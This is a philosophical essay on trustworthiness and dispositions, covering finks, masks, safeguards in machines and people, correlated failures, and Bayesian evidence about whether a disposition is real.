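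We can't tell from either figure whether George is simply *trustworthy* to wash the dishes, because that depends on a threshold that varies with the context in which someone makes the claim. The threshold is plausibly higher for professional dishwashers in a restaurant than for teenagers at home, so George's employer might correctly say that he isn't trustworthy while his mother correctly says that he is.

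When we call someone trustworthy without naming a task, the context determines which actions are relevant, and then how strong the person's disposition must be for each. Kelp and Simion call these the breadth and depth of the threshold. In "a trustworthy physician", the word "physician" helps to select actions such as diagnosing illnesses and prescribing drugs. The speaker's interests also matter, since a patient may have different actions in mind from someone with a stake in the hospital. In "Ann is trustworthy", only the speaker's interests select the actions.

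Suppose that in suitable conditions Ann keeps 98 per cent of the secrets she ought to keep, repays 96 per cent of her debts and arrives on time for 60 per cent of her appointments. A friend is deciding whether to confide in her. If only secrets are relevant and the required depth is 95 per cent, he speaks truly when he calls her trustworthy. Ann's sister needs a driver who will get her to hospital appointments on time, so she speaks truly when she says that Ann is not trustworthy. Kelp and Simion also allow people to qualify in different ways. A context might require either secrecy and repayment or secrecy and punctuality. Ann would then qualify by the first route, and a discreet friend who was never late but never repaid a loan would qualify by the second.

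The phrase "suitable conditions" raises the same difficulty as "normal conditions" did for dispositions in general. In another of Simion and Willard-Kyle's examples, George is asked to look after a dog and does so only because his parents go to great lengths to make sure of it. Simion and Willard-Kyle say that George is not trustworthy in this matter. Yet if his parents always step in, the probability that he looks after the dog when he should may be close to 100 per cent. To get the right verdict, the account must either count such help as an unsuitable condition or require that George's success come from something in him.

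### Three versions of Ann

None of these philosophers discusses Ann, but their accounts imply fairly clear verdicts about the loyal Ann who talks after the anaesthetic and the disloyal Ann whose sister talks over her. They also imply verdicts about a third Ann, who keeps quiet only because she fears that her friend, who knows she has inflated her expenses, would report her.

| Account | The anaesthetic makes her tell | She keeps quiet only from fear | Her sister prevents her from telling |
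|---|---|---|---|
| Baier | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy | Not trustworthy |
| Jones | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy | Not trustworthy |
| Potter | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy | Not trustworthy |
| Hawley | Trustworthy, unless she should have foreseen the problem | Trustworthy, if the fear is dependable | Not trustworthy |
| Kelp and Simion | Trustworthy | Trustworthy, if the fear is dependable | Not trustworthy |

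On all five accounts, Ann can be trustworthy even if the secret gets out, and untrustworthy even if it stays safe. Jones explicitly allows for the anaesthetic, since she says a trustworthy person either does what she is trusted to do or has an explanation that excuses her. Hawley's verdict needs a qualification because she requires people not to promise more than they can manage. Ann may therefore be at fault if she knew that anaesthetics made her talkative and still didn't take a taxi.

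The accounts disagree only about whether fear is the right kind of basis for trustworthiness. Their defenders could agree that the frightened Ann would keep the secret as long as her friend could report her, and would talk once she had left the company. Even so, behaviour may explain some of the dislike of fear, because a loyal Ann would keep the secret after she left.

Kelsall (2022), in *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’*, compares Count Dracula's servant Renfield with Van Helsing. Renfield obeys Dracula out of fear and a desire for immortality, and these motives are so strong that nothing can override them. Van Helsing helps his friends because he cares about them, but in some very unlikely circumstances he could be persuaded to abandon them. Renfield is more reliable, yet many people would hesitate to call him more trustworthy. If they are right, a person's motives matter to trustworthiness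 in themselves, apart from their effect on reliability.

The problem with fear in particular seems to be that fear of punishment usually depends on someone else's power. Dracula could lose his power without any prior change in Renfield, and Ann's friend could lose his hold over her because the company threw out its old expense claims. What Renfield would do if he stopped being afraid doesn't explain the problem, because any disposition is at risk if its basis goes. Van Helsing would abandon his friends too if he stopped caring about them.

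Kelsall argues that the relationship between two people determines whether the motive matters. In his closest case to Ann's, Charlie keeps John's secret only because John is rich and well connected. John thinks they are close friends and would be deeply hurt to learn the truth. Kelsall distinguishes trusting someone *to* do something from trusting him *as* a friend or colleague, for example. One might say that Charlie can be trusted to keep the secret but fails as a friend, because friends are supposed to care about each other. If a personnel administrator kept the same secret only because she was afraid of losing her job, few people would complain that she had fallen short as an administrator.

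This explains why intuitions about fear vary so much from case to case. It probably won't convince Baier's followers, who can say that we merely rely on the administrator. But it suggests that even if Ann's friend accepts Hawley's account or Kelp and Simion's, he should not be satisfied with its verdict when Ann is afraid, because he wanted a friend who would keep his secret and Ann would tell it if she were not afraid.

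### Doing more than duty requires

Defining trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil obligations seems to leave out people who do more than they have to. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory. In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Dong-yong Choi (not the Choi who defends the simple conditional analysis) imagines two navigation devices that are equally disposed to guide vehicles. Device A is obliged to do so and device B is not. Choi thinks B is more trustworthy than A because it guides vehicles without being obliged to. A human example would be a stranger on a train who overhears the friend's secret and keeps it out of kindness, if we assume she has no duty to.

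Kelp and Simion had argued that obligations matter because betrayal does. A café owner, for example, has no right to feel betrayed when a regular customer goes elsewhere one morning, since the customer was never obliged to come. Choi replies that the feeling of betrayal is a poor test. Rich people may be obliged to give money to the poor because it is the right thing to do, even if no poor person has a right to the money. If they keep it, they fail in an obligation, but it would be out of place for the poor to feel betrayed. So although nobody can feel betrayed by the stranger on the train, her discretion may still be relevant to her trustworthiness.

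Kelp and Simion (2024) reply in *Trustworthy AI* by distinguishing three views of supererogation. Some philosophers think there are no supererogatory acts and that the acts we call supererogatory are really obligatory. Others think there is an obligation, but one that nobody should enforce or that people have an excuse or permission not to fulfil. On both views, someone disposed to do more is also more strongly disposed to fulfil her obligations, so she can count as more trustworthy on the account. Only the third view, that such acts involve no obligation at all, could be a problem for the account, and Kelp and Simion reject it.

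Kelp and Simion also doubt that it would cause much trouble. Suppose two nurseries have identical records except that one gives each child a sticker on Fridays. Parents may prefer the nursery with the stickers, but the stickers don't make it more trustworthy. If one nursery instead serves more fruit, it may well seem more trustworthy, but then, they say, it is fulfilling a moral or social obligation to feed children healthily. If it serves far more fruit than any child needs, the impression of greater trustworthiness fades.

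The nursery example answers part of the objection, but both nurseries are obliged to look after children, while Choi's device B has no obligation to navigate. Simion and Willard-Kyle say that nobody can be trustworthy to do something, except trivially, without an obligation to do it. This seems to conflict with their description of the obligation as the trigger of the disposition, since a disposition can exist before its trigger occurs, as a glass can be fragile before anyone strikes it. Likewise, the stranger on the train could already be disposed to keep the secret if she were obliged to, and so could count as trustworthy on their account. She would still not count as *more* trustworthy than someone with an equally strong disposition who had made a promise. That seems acceptable, because we admire her mainly for her kindness.

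### Having the disposition and exercising it

Ann's friend may want to know why Ann kept quiet on a particular afternoon, as well as what she is like. Carter, in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to such occasions. They have studied trust as something the truster does, but trustworthiness only as something the trusted person has. He proposes to evaluate what both people do the way Sosa evaluates an archer's shot, by asking whether it is successful, competent and apt.

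Suppose someone lends money to a trustworthy borrower, who repays it this time only because a third party has threatened her. According to Carter, mere reliance succeeds however the money comes back, but trust aims for the borrower to repay *through* her trustworthiness. Here, her trustworthiness played no part in the repayment.

Carter also describes ways in which an online repayment can fall short. These are his cases, with an ordinary repayment added for comparison.

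| What happens | Successful? | Competent? | Apt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The borrower enters the right details and the money arrives normally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She enters the right details, one glitch diverts the money and a second glitch corrects the first | Yes | Yes | No |
| She means to send it to the wrong account but accidentally sends it to the right one | Yes | No | No |
| She enters the right details but a glitch diverts the money | No | Yes | No |
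| She means to send it to the wrong account and does | No | No | No |

The anaesthetised Ann resembles the borrower whose money a glitch diverts, since she is trustworthy but unsuccessful. The Ann whose sister talks over her resembles the borrower who accidentally types the right account number. Only Carter's distinction identifies another version of Ann, who is loyal and was about to change the subject when her sister happened to interrupt. She has the disposition and the secret is safe, but she did not keep it safe by exercising the disposition.

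Ann's friend wanted his secret kept and he wanted a loyal friend. He has both, so his trust probably hasn't failed in any way that should bother him. The distinction matters more when he decides what to conclude from that afternoon, because Ann would have stayed silent even if she had been disloyal, so her silence doesn't show that she is loyal.

The truster can also fall short. Someone who trusts indiscriminately might happen to confide a secret to the one honest person in a village of tricksters. She keeps it because she is trustworthy, but his trust succeeds only by luck. Carter thinks the exchange goes as it should only when the truster also succeeds through competence. One could object that it is enough for a trustworthy person to do as she was asked because she is trustworthy. Carter replies that this explains what went right but overlooks the truster's luck, though he still rates the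 exchange highly when luck is its only defect.

In an earlier paper, *On behalf of a bi-level account of trust* (2019), Carter explains what it takes to be good at trusting. A skilled prosecutor who has been drugged and locked in the courthouse basement cannot win a case that day, but she keeps her skill, like the archer in the fog. Carter therefore judges a person's competence to trust by whether the people he trusted would usually come through if he were in a normal state of mind, nobody had tricked him into trusting, and the task did not involve extraordinary risk, effort or skill. Being deceived by an elaborate fraud need not count against his competence.

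### When trust strengthens the disposition

Trusting people can change them, whereas Carter's archer does not change the target by aiming at it. McGeer and Pettit claim that being trusted can strengthen the disposition that the truster relies on. Kelsall reports that they understand trustworthiness as a capacity to respond to other people's dependence, which can be strong in two ways. It is dependable if it works in many situations, and durable if it resists things that might disrupt it, such as fear or a bribe. They compare it to the strength of a man who can lift heavy weights on most occasions but runs away in terror if he sees a mouse, so his strength is dependable but not durable.

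Suppose Tom gossips about everyone in the office, but Ann's friend tells him about the illness anyway and says he is counting on Tom to keep it quiet. Tom now has a new reason to stay silent, because he knows someone will suffer if he talks. He also knows the friend thinks well enough of him to take the risk, and he would like to keep that good opinion. Pettit gives this wish for esteem an important role. If Tom keeps quiet for these reasons a few times, he may begin to see himself as someone who keeps secrets and find it easier to resist the next temptation.

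The wish for esteem may not be enough alone. Jones groups Pettit's account with Hardin's, as attempts to substitute a self-interested motive for a better one, and her objection to fear suggests the problem. If Tom cares only about looking good, he has no reason to keep quiet once he is sure that the friend will never find out. The process is more convincing if Tom first acts for esteem and then comes to care about the friend's dependence on him. Jones describes something like this. She thinks that most people are "almost trustworthy" in a great many matters, and that a truster can help by giving them a picture of themselves as competent and responsive, which they then try to live up to. Adults do the same when they tell children that somebody is counting on them.

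This looks rather like a fink, since the friend's trust seems to make Tom reliable just when the friend needs him to be. But Martin's wire goes dead again when contact ends, while Tom may stay discreet for years. The electro-fink is also a separate machine, whereas trust works through Tom's understanding of what the friend has said to him. And the friend's trust may be both the stimulus and what changes Tom.

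Tom may always have been disposed to take other people's dependence seriously, but nobody had told him anything in confidence before this conversation. If so, his friend's trust only triggered a disposition he already had. On Jones's account, he was then trustworthy all along, because he *would* have taken the friend's dependence as a compelling reason if the friend had counted on him.

Alternatively, Tom may have been indifferent to other people's dependence until the friend's confidence surprised him into caring. In that case, the trust gave him a disposition he had lacked. This is a problem for the wording of Jones's definition, which has the same form as the simple conditional analysis. Even the indifferent Tom would take the friend's dependence as a compelling reason if the friend counted on him, because being counted on would change him, so the definition counts him as already trustworthy.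 Lewis's way of dealing with finks gives a better verdict. Tom was not trustworthy until the friend trusted him, because he did not yet have the property that would make him respond.

Real people are seldom so clear-cut. Tom probably cared a little about other people's dependence before the conversation and cares more now, which McGeer and Pettit could describe as an increase in durability. If trustworthiness comes in degrees, he was somewhat trustworthy before and the conversation made him more so. Whether he had already passed the threshold depends on how much the friend stood to lose.

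Jones says that trust is *fitting* when the trusted person is trustworthy, but that people can also have good reasons to trust someone who is not. Her account of hopeful trust applies to the parents who lend their teenager the car. If he is still careless when they lend it to him, their trust is not fitting, but it may be justified if it is likely to make him more careful. Their trust becomes fitting if he becomes trustworthy as a result.

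A person who is reliable only when trusted can disappoint people who do not trust him. If Tom found a letter about a friend's illness on the photocopier, the friend would not know that Tom had read it, so she could not be counting on him in particular. Jones's definition of trustworthiness would not require Tom to keep quiet, but Kelp and Simion's would if he had an obligation to. The friend would be wise to find out which secrets Tom keeps when nobody has asked him to.

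## Safeguards and the boundary of the trusted system

A hospital sterilises its surgical instruments in a steel chamber full of steam. A thermostat normally switches the heater off at 134 degrees. If the thermostat stuck and there were no other safeguard, the heater would keep running until the chamber burst. To prevent this, the steriliser has a cut-off that disconnects the heater when the pressure gets too high. The staff call the steriliser safe, but they would not call the heater safe by itself.

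Another hospital bought a cheaper model without a cut-off and pays a technician to stand beside it, who would unplug it in time if the thermostat stuck. Its chamber is no more likely to burst than that of the model with a cut-off, but many people would rather say that the technician keeps everyone safe than that the machine is safe. To decide whether they are right, we need to know whether a thing's dispositions can depend on its surroundings, and whether a safeguard inside a thing removes a dangerous disposition or only blocks it.

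### Lewis's duplicates

Many philosophers have held that all dispositions are intrinsic. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis states the thesis as the claim that exact duplicates have the same dispositions if the same laws of nature govern them. The condition about laws matters to anyone who thinks the laws could have been different. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes duplicates of a fragile glass in worlds where a struck glass bends gently and then recovers its shape.

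Lewis imagines a sorcerer who would toughen his favourite glass the instant anyone struck it. Lewis argues that the glass is still disposed to break if struck, because it is an exact duplicate of an unprotected glass that is disposed to break, and exact duplicates have the same dispositions. Lewis also concludes that the sorcerer's glass is not disposed to lose its fragility when struck, because the unprotected glass isn't. If the sorcerer's glass survived a blow, the sorcerer's disposition would be the cause. By the same reasoning, the cheaper steriliser is disposed to burst when its thermostat sticks, because a duplicate in an empty room is, and only the technician is disposed to prevent the burst.

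The glasses in the example are duplicates by stipulation, and hardly anyone would deny that an unprotected glass is disposed to break. Critics reject the claim that duplicates are disposed alike. Lewis doesn't prove this claim, but says that it conflicts with the simple conditional analysis and that the analysis seems to him less compelling.

For readers who distrust examples about sorcerers, Lewis adds one about a man called Willie. Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he has a very big brother who is neither, and anyone who bothered Willie would get hurt. Lewis thinks we should credit this to a disposition of the brother's, because its causal basis is an intrinsic property of the brother. He accepts that, on his view, if negative charge turned out to depend on some surrounding aether, electrons would not be disposed to repel one another. He would rather risk that surprising result than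 say that the disposition belongs to Willie.

It isn't obvious what the wrong thing is, though. Lewis introduces Willie as a dangerous man to mess with, and anyone thinking of picking a fight with him has good reason to believe it. If that description is true of Willie and is about what would happen to people who messed with him, it looks very much as though it describes a disposition he has because of his brother.

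### Keys, weight and vulnerability

The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argues that there are dispositions of this kind. A well-known example, which comes from Sydney Shoemaker, is a key's disposition to open his front door. The argument runs as follows:

1. The key is disposed to open the front door.
2. If Shoemaker replaces the lock with one of a different kind, the key is no longer disposed to open the front door.
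3. Replacing the lock makes no intrinsic difference to the key.

The key can therefore lose this disposition without any intrinsic change, so the disposition is not intrinsic. Shoemaker would reject the first premise, because he thinks the words "disposed to open Shoemaker's front door" do not express a genuine property. George Molnar thinks they express a disposition to open locks of a certain type. The key keeps that disposition whatever happens to the door, so on his view the second premise is false.

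McKitrick argues that such replies fail and adds other cases, including weight, visibility and vulnerability. In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield gives McKitrick's definition of weight as roughly a disposition to produce a certain reading on a properly built scale in the thing's own gravitational field. A bag of flour on the Moon would produce a lower reading than its exact duplicate on Earth.

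Molnar's rewording is fairly natural for the key but much less so for vulnerability. Suppose two soldiers are exact duplicates, and only one is wearing armour. Both are disposed to suffer wounds when attacked without armour, and this disposition is perhaps intrinsic. But nobody would call them equally vulnerable, and their commander has good reason to care about the difference.

Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, appeals to the intuition that an object has a disposition even in a possible world that contains nothing else. A fragile glass alone in the universe still seems fragile. The intuition is weaker evidence that vulnerability is intrinsic. A soldier alone in the universe has no armour, so he may be vulnerable partly because of what his surroundings lack.

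Choi argues that if some dispositions are extrinsic, Lewis can no longer use the general thesis that dispositions are intrinsic to support his case against the simple conditional analysis. A defender of Lewis could instead claim only that fragility is intrinsic, which is all that the sorcerer's glass example requires.

The word "safe" seems closer to "vulnerable" than to "fragile", because whether something is safe can depend on its surroundings. People call a harbour safe because of its sea wall, and they call a ladder safe while someone is holding it. Likewise, the cheaper steriliser is safe where a technician attends it, but an identical machine in an unattended basement is not. If safety were intrinsic, neither machine would be safe, and we would need another word for the difference between them. When a salesman calls the cheaper machine safe, the buyer should ask whether that depends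 on having the technician.

### A safeguard inside the glass

The first steriliser's safeguard is part of the steriliser, so a duplicate would have a cut-off too, and we cannot use Lewis's comparison to show that the steriliser is disposed to burst. Choi gives a similar example of an object with the same microstructure as a fragile glass and another intrinsic property that would remove this microstructure if anyone struck the object. Philosophers call such a property an intrinsic fink, though in the terms used so far it is a reverse-cycle fink inside the object.

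Choi denies that the object is fragile. He contrasts it with a triangle that would turn into a rectangle as soon as someone began to count its corners. The cause of this change is intrinsic to the triangle, yet it is plainly a triangle until someone starts counting. Choi concludes that dispositions, unlike shapes, cannot coexist with intrinsic finks.

He supports this with two tests that he thinks guide our judgements. The first is whether the thing would show the manifestation if the stimulus occurred. The second is whether it is clear enough that some possible duplicate, under the same laws, has the disposition. The sorcerer's glass fails the first test but passes the second, because its unprotected duplicates are clearly fragile. The object with the intrinsic fink fails both, since every duplicate has the same fink. This argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks the object is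 fragile, because they will think its duplicates are fragile too.

Handfield agrees with Choi's verdict and changes Lewis's example to make it clearer. In Handfield's version, the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance rather than waiting for someone to strike it, so that it would turn itself rubbery if struck. It is far from clear that this glass is fragile, and Handfield thinks it has an odd form of non-fragility.

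Handfield also notices that the duplicate test won't work for extrinsic dispositions such as vulnerability, but the intuition is at least as strong for them. A sorcerer enchants an unarmoured soldier so that he will grow scales before any blow lands, or the soldier takes a hormone that would heal any wound almost at once. Handfield finds it obvious that the soldier is no longer vulnerable.

He reasons that when we call a thing disposed to break, we mean, roughly, that its whole intrinsic state would cause it to break if someone struck it and nothing outside interfered. An intrinsic fink is part of that state, so adding one to a fragile glass gives the glass a different state, which would not cause it to break. On this view, it is a confusion to speak of a fragile glass with an intrinsic fink.

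Opponents reject the claim about the whole state, and one of Handfield's examples may support their view. He imagines an object with a built-in jet engine that switches on whenever someone weighs it, so that the scale gives a false reading. One might well think that the object's weight has not changed and that the engine is an intrinsic fink. Handfield replies that, if so, weight in the ordinary sense is not a disposition. His reply is consistent, but it makes his claim hard to refute, because he can say the same of any property that an object seems to keep despite an intrinsic fink.

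### Strong men, birds and berries

*Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle 2015) retells two examples that Randolph Clarke uses to defend intrinsic finks and masks. In the first, a strong man acquires an intrinsic property that would sap his strength whenever he touched a heavy object, but he still seems strong until he touches one. In the second, Clarke remembers playing American football when he was eight or nine. He broke free of the defenders and ran for the goal, but dropped the ball on the way. He thinks he was able to score, and that his own tendency to drop the ball masked this ability.

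Choi replies that such reasoning leads to absurd conclusions. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that disposes metals to rust, but it does not rust because its first contact with oxygen forms a dense layer of oxide that protects the metal underneath. If the strong man is still strong, it seems that aluminium is disposed to rust and the oxide masks the disposition. Likewise, a healthy bird's weight would dispose it to fall out of the sky, and its ability to fly would mask this disposition. Clarke answers that we can treat some cases one way and some the other, and Choi demands a principled way to tell them apart.

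*Finkish Dispositions* allowed that a thing could be disposed both to break and not to break, but Choi's cases need a rule for when this is plausible. *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions* (2016) proposes a new test for intrinsic finks in response to Choi's examples. Kittle's proposal is different and starts with a metallurgist called Ally, who works in a laboratory kept at 10 to 20 degrees above absolute zero. There she sorts metal rods by whether they are disposed to break when dropped from about a metre and a half, and in her kitchen she sorts her crockery the same way. In the laboratory she calls some rods disposed to break that she would call not disposed to break at home, yet she doesn't contradict herself or change what she means by "break" or "drop". She is ascribing two different dispositions, and we need to know the circumstances to tell which one she means.

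So the bird may well be disposed to fall in a vacuum, or at a height of 10 to 20 kilometres. Calling it disposed to fall seems absurd only because we assume circumstances in which it can fly. Kittle adds that dispositions differ in how often they must manifest. If a bird must stay up in 90 per cent of cases to count as disposed to fly, it cannot also be disposed to fall in those circumstances unless falling in 10 per cent of cases is enough. A boy might count as disposed to score if he succeeds on 30 per cent of his runs, and as disposed to drop the ball if he drops it on 20 per cent, so young Clarke could easily have both dispositions. Kittle's rule is that ascribing two opposed dispositions is absurd when both are strong and their circumstances are either the same or nested one within the other. Choi has since replied to him.

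Anthony Everett also accepts intrinsic finks and masks, as does Lauren Ashwell, who gives what may be the most persuasive example. A berry has poisonous flesh and an indigestible skin. Someone who swallows it whole comes to no harm, but Ashwell thinks the berry is poisonous and its skin masks the poison. Peeling the berry seems to uncover a disposition it already had. The example is awkward for theories on which we identify a thing's dispositions by varying only its surroundings, since the skin is part of the berry.

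Much of the disagreement comes from holding different properties fixed. If we fix only the chemistry of the berry's flesh, then in many possibilities the flesh has no skin around it and harms whoever eats it, so the berry counts as disposed to cause harm. If we fix all the berry's intrinsic properties, the skin is always there and the berry is hardly ever harmful. Ashwell calls a disposition "superficial" if nothing inside the thing would ordinarily stop it from showing. A peeled berry is therefore superficially poisonous, but a whole one is not, because its skin ordinarily prevents the harm.

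Choi worries that allowing intrinsic masks attributes too many dispositions to things. Suppose scientists found that every grain of rice contains a lethal compound, mixed inseparably with its antidote. If intrinsic masks are possible, rice is poisonous, and we would have to know a good deal of chemistry before we could use the word "poisonous" in ordinary conversation. One can answer that a host who tells her guests the rice is not poisonous is talking about superficial dispositions. That seems right about the host, but it also means that the disposition we usually care about belongs to the thing with all its safeguards in place.

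### Owen's temper

Owen is a night porter with a violent temper. When patients insult him he badly wants to hit them, but for fifteen years he has put his hands in his pockets and left the room instead. Is he disposed to hit people who insult him?

Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, consider a similar question about arithmetic. Someone who knows how to add would still go wrong, or die, before finishing a long enough sum. Some philosophers say she is disposed to give the right answer but other dispositions of hers interfere. Handfield and Bird reply that at least some of these interfering dispositions are inside her and more or less permanent, so she has no straightforward disposition to follow the rule for addition. By their reasoning, Owen has no straightforward disposition to hit people, because his self-control is inside him and has lasted fifteen years.

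Someone who sides with Ashwell would say that Owen does have the disposition and that his self-control masks it. If a drug took away his self-control and he hit a patient, the drug would seem to have revealed something about him, as peeling does about the berry. Handfield could answer that the drug changed Owen's intrinsic state and so gave him a new disposition. He could also say that Owen seems violent underneath because he is disposed to feel a strong urge to hit people, and that he shows this disposition every time someone insults him.

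Whichever description we prefer, Owen's self-control counts towards his trustworthiness in a way that a colleague's grip on his arm would not. He does what Jones, Kelp and Simion all expect of a trustworthy person if he keeps his hands in his pockets because he knows that patients depend on him. If a colleague has to hold him back, he is more like Ann when her sister talks over her. A nurse could still prefer to work with a porter who never wanted to hit anyone, since that porter has no urge he might fail to control.

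### The heater and the steriliser

An engineer can take out a heater and examine it separately, but nobody can do that with Owen's temper. Whittle (2010) notes in *Dispositional Abilities* that Bird distinguishes his pile of uranium from the larger object made up of the pile and the lowered boron rods. For Bird, the pile is still disposed to chain-react when the rods are lowered, but the larger object is not. The two claims don't conflict, because they are about different objects.

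Whittle also shows how to draw the distinction for a single thing. She calls a disposition or ability global if it concerns a wide range of circumstances and local if it concerns particular ones. In her example, Sally freezes whenever her aunt is present, so she has the global ability to sing but lacks the local ability to sing in front of her aunt. Similarly, the pile has the global disposition to chain-react but lacks the local disposition to do so with the rods lowered.

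If we treat the steriliser as Bird treats the pile, philosophers who disagree about intrinsic masks can agree about most of the hospital equipment.

| | If intrinsic interferers are impossible | If they are possible |
|---|---|---|
| The heater in the first steriliser | Disposed to overheat the chamber; the cut-off interferes from outside the heater | The same |
| The first steriliser, including its cut-off | Not disposed to burst | May be disposed to burst, with the cut-off interfering from inside |
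| The cheaper steriliser, without its technician | Disposed to burst; the technician interferes from outside | The same |

Only the middle row is in dispute. The cut-off is outside the heater but inside the steriliser, so the argument about intrinsic interferers arises only when we ask about the whole machine. We could also draw a wider boundary around the cheaper steriliser and its technician, and call that system safe. That boundary is reasonable for a hospital that employs her, but it would be misleading in an advertisement for the machine.

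Whoever maintains the steriliser also has to consider the heater on its own. The heater was always disposed to overheat, and if an engineer takes it out and connects it to another tank, the complete machine's good record is little evidence of how it will behave there.

### When the safeguard fails

The manager who signs for the steriliser doesn't need to settle the philosophical disagreement about the middle row, because both sides expect the machine to do the same things. A more pressing question for her is whether the safeguard will stay with the machine if it moves. If the hospital sells the first steriliser to a clinic, the cut-off goes with it, but if the other hospital sells the cheaper one, its technician stays behind. Similarly, Owen will take his self-control to his next job, but not the calm supervisor who sends him home when he is tired.

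A safeguard inside a machine may still fail when the machine is moved. A cut-off that depends on the building's compressed air, for example, would stop working in a clinic that has none. People can also remove or disable an internal safeguard. A cook can peel a berry, and a technician who is tired of false alarms can disable a cut-off with a short piece of wire.

The manager should also ask whether the emergency could disable the safeguard before it acts. Suppose the cut-off's sensor responds slowly and heat above 160 degrees destroys it. If the temperature rises slowly, the sensor detects the rising pressure in time for the cut-off to disconnect the heater, but if the temperature rises quickly, the sensor melts first. The cut-off would then pass every slow test and still be useless in the worst failures. Lewis's circuit breaker also has to act in time. Similarly, the way Owen has responded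 to fifteen years of ordinary rudeness may not show how he would respond if someone mocked him about his dead son, because such an insult could provoke his temper and overwhelm his self-control at the same moment.

Even when neither part damages the other, a single event can damage both. Suppose 10,000 sterilisers start work. The thermostat is stuck in 100 of them, and the cut-off has failed in 100. A chamber bursts only if its steriliser has both faults. If the faults are independent, 1 in 100 of the machines with a stuck thermostat also has a failed cut-off, so on average one chamber bursts.

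Now suppose that overnight power surges caused half of the faults by welding shut the contacts in both the thermostat and the cut-off of 50 machines. The other 50 stuck thermostats and the other 50 dead cut-offs occur independently among the remaining 9,950 machines, so on average about 0.25 of those machines (50 × 50 ÷ 9,950) have both faults. In total, about 50 chambers burst.

| | Independent faults | Surges cause half the faults |
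|---|---|---|
| Stuck thermostats | 100 | 100 |
| Dead cut-offs | 100 | 100 |
| Machines with both faults | 1 | About 50 |

An inspector who examined only thermostats, or only cut-offs, would find the same 1 per cent of faults on either morning. Multiplying the two fault rates gives the right answer for the first morning but is wrong by a factor of 50 for the second. Improving the cut-off in other respects would not help much, because 50 chambers would still burst even if it failed only in surges. The same number would burst if every machine had a second cut-off that surges destroyed in the same way. Keeping surges out of the machines would reduce the average number of burst chambers to about 0.25.

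For this reason, a safeguard outside the machine can be better than one inside it. A built-in cut-off is likely to share its power supply, heat and maintenance with the part it guards, whereas the technician with her hand near the plug doesn't depend on that power supply. Similarly, a few drinks would make Owen quicker to anger and weaken his self-control. A sober colleague could still hold him back, but he will lose that safeguard when he changes jobs.

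## Evidence that a disposition is real

Suppose Owen applies for a job at another hospital. His old supervisor writes, truthfully, that he has not hit a patient in fifteen years. The new employer still can't tell whether Owen controlled his temper or a colleague caught his arm each time. Fifteen more years of the same record would not settle the question, because both explanations predict it.

### What another success adds

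The hospital manager has a similar problem with a new generator, and it is easier to quantify. She bought it from a contractor with a bad reputation. Before the first power cut, she assigns a probability of 0.45 to the generator being sound, 0.05 to it being dead but having a hidden motor that turns its alternator, and 0.5 to it being dead and having no such motor. She assumes that either a sound generator or a hidden motor would keep the lights on in 99 power cuts out of 100.

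When the lights stay on in the first power cut, she can revise these figures by Bayes' rule. She multiplies the probability of each possibility by the chance that the lights would stay on if it were true, then divides each result by the total so that they add up to 1. The probability of a dead generator without help falls to 0. The sound generator gets 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.4455, and the dead generator with help gets 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495. After the division these become 0.9 and 0.1, so her confidence that the generator is sound has doubled.

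The second success doesn't change her probabilities. The products are now 0.9 × 0.99 and 0.1 × 0.99, and the 0.99 cancels when she divides each by their sum, leaving 0.9 and 0.1 again. The same would be true after a thousand successes.

She then asks an electrician to disconnect everything behind the wall and stages a power cut. A sound generator would still start 99 per cent of the time. The imitation would keep the lights on only 5 per cent of the time, perhaps because the electrician had missed a cable. If the lights stay on, the probability that the generator is sound rises to 0.891 ÷ (0.891 + 0.005), or about 0.994.

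| What has happened | Probability that the generator is sound |
|---|---|
| No power cut yet | 0.45 |
| One ordinary success | 0.9 |
| A thousand ordinary successes | 0.9 |
| Ordinary successes, then one success with the motor disconnected | About 0.994 |
| Ordinary successes, then one failure with the motor disconnected | About 0.087 |

This holds only if the imitation is good. If the hidden motor worked in only seven power cuts out of ten, ten more ordinary successes would raise the probability from 0.9 to about 0.997, because a motor that unreliable would probably have failed by then.

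The manager can use a long record to estimate how often the lights go out. If the failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 independent trials without a failure would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. So 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But that figure applies to the generator together with anything else that helped keep the lights on, and only in conditions like those in the trials.

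Suppose the engineers test the generator every Tuesday at noon for six years, or roughly 300 times. One in 50 real power cuts happens on a night of hard frost, when the generator never starts. The noon tests would never detect this failure, but a random sample of 300 real power cuts would almost certainly include at least one on such a night.

### Other ways to find out

Disconnecting the motor was informative because it would stop the imitation but leave a working generator unaffected. Alfano says in *A plague on both your houses* that scientists can study a disposition by systematically varying whether the thing that supposedly has it is in the conditions that should trigger it. To detect a mimic, they also have to vary the suspected interferer. Power cuts alone, even if the manager staged them at every hour of the day, would not expose a good hidden motor, because it would cope with them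 all.

Someone testing a hospital's generator is unlikely to disconnect a motor she has never thought of, so it helps to know about the causal basis, meaning the parts that make the generator work. An engineer who opens the casing and finds a seized engine knows the generator is dead, even if he has no idea what has been keeping the lights on. If the engine is sound, he can also say something about untested conditions. For example, he may know how much power the generator's type of battery loses at −15 degrees. He might overlook a cracked part, so the hospital should still run some trials, but he can suggest which ones.

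Finding out why a person behaves well is the closest we can get to inspecting the mechanism inside a machine. If Ann keeps a friend's secret, he may want to know whether she does so out of loyalty or because he could report her false expense claims. Once she learns that the company has thrown the old claims away, she still has a reason to keep the secret if she is loyal, but not if she was only afraid of being reported. Asking her is less useful, because she would say she was loyal even if she were afraid.

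Ann would give her friend better evidence if she told him something to her own disadvantage, such as that anaesthetics make her talkative. Hinchman and Westlund (2023), in *Trust, Mistrust, and Autonomy*, think that a trustworthy person takes some responsibility for making the truster aware of important evidence against trusting her. A clever fraud could also confess to a small weakness, but after Ann's warning her friend would at least know when to be careful.

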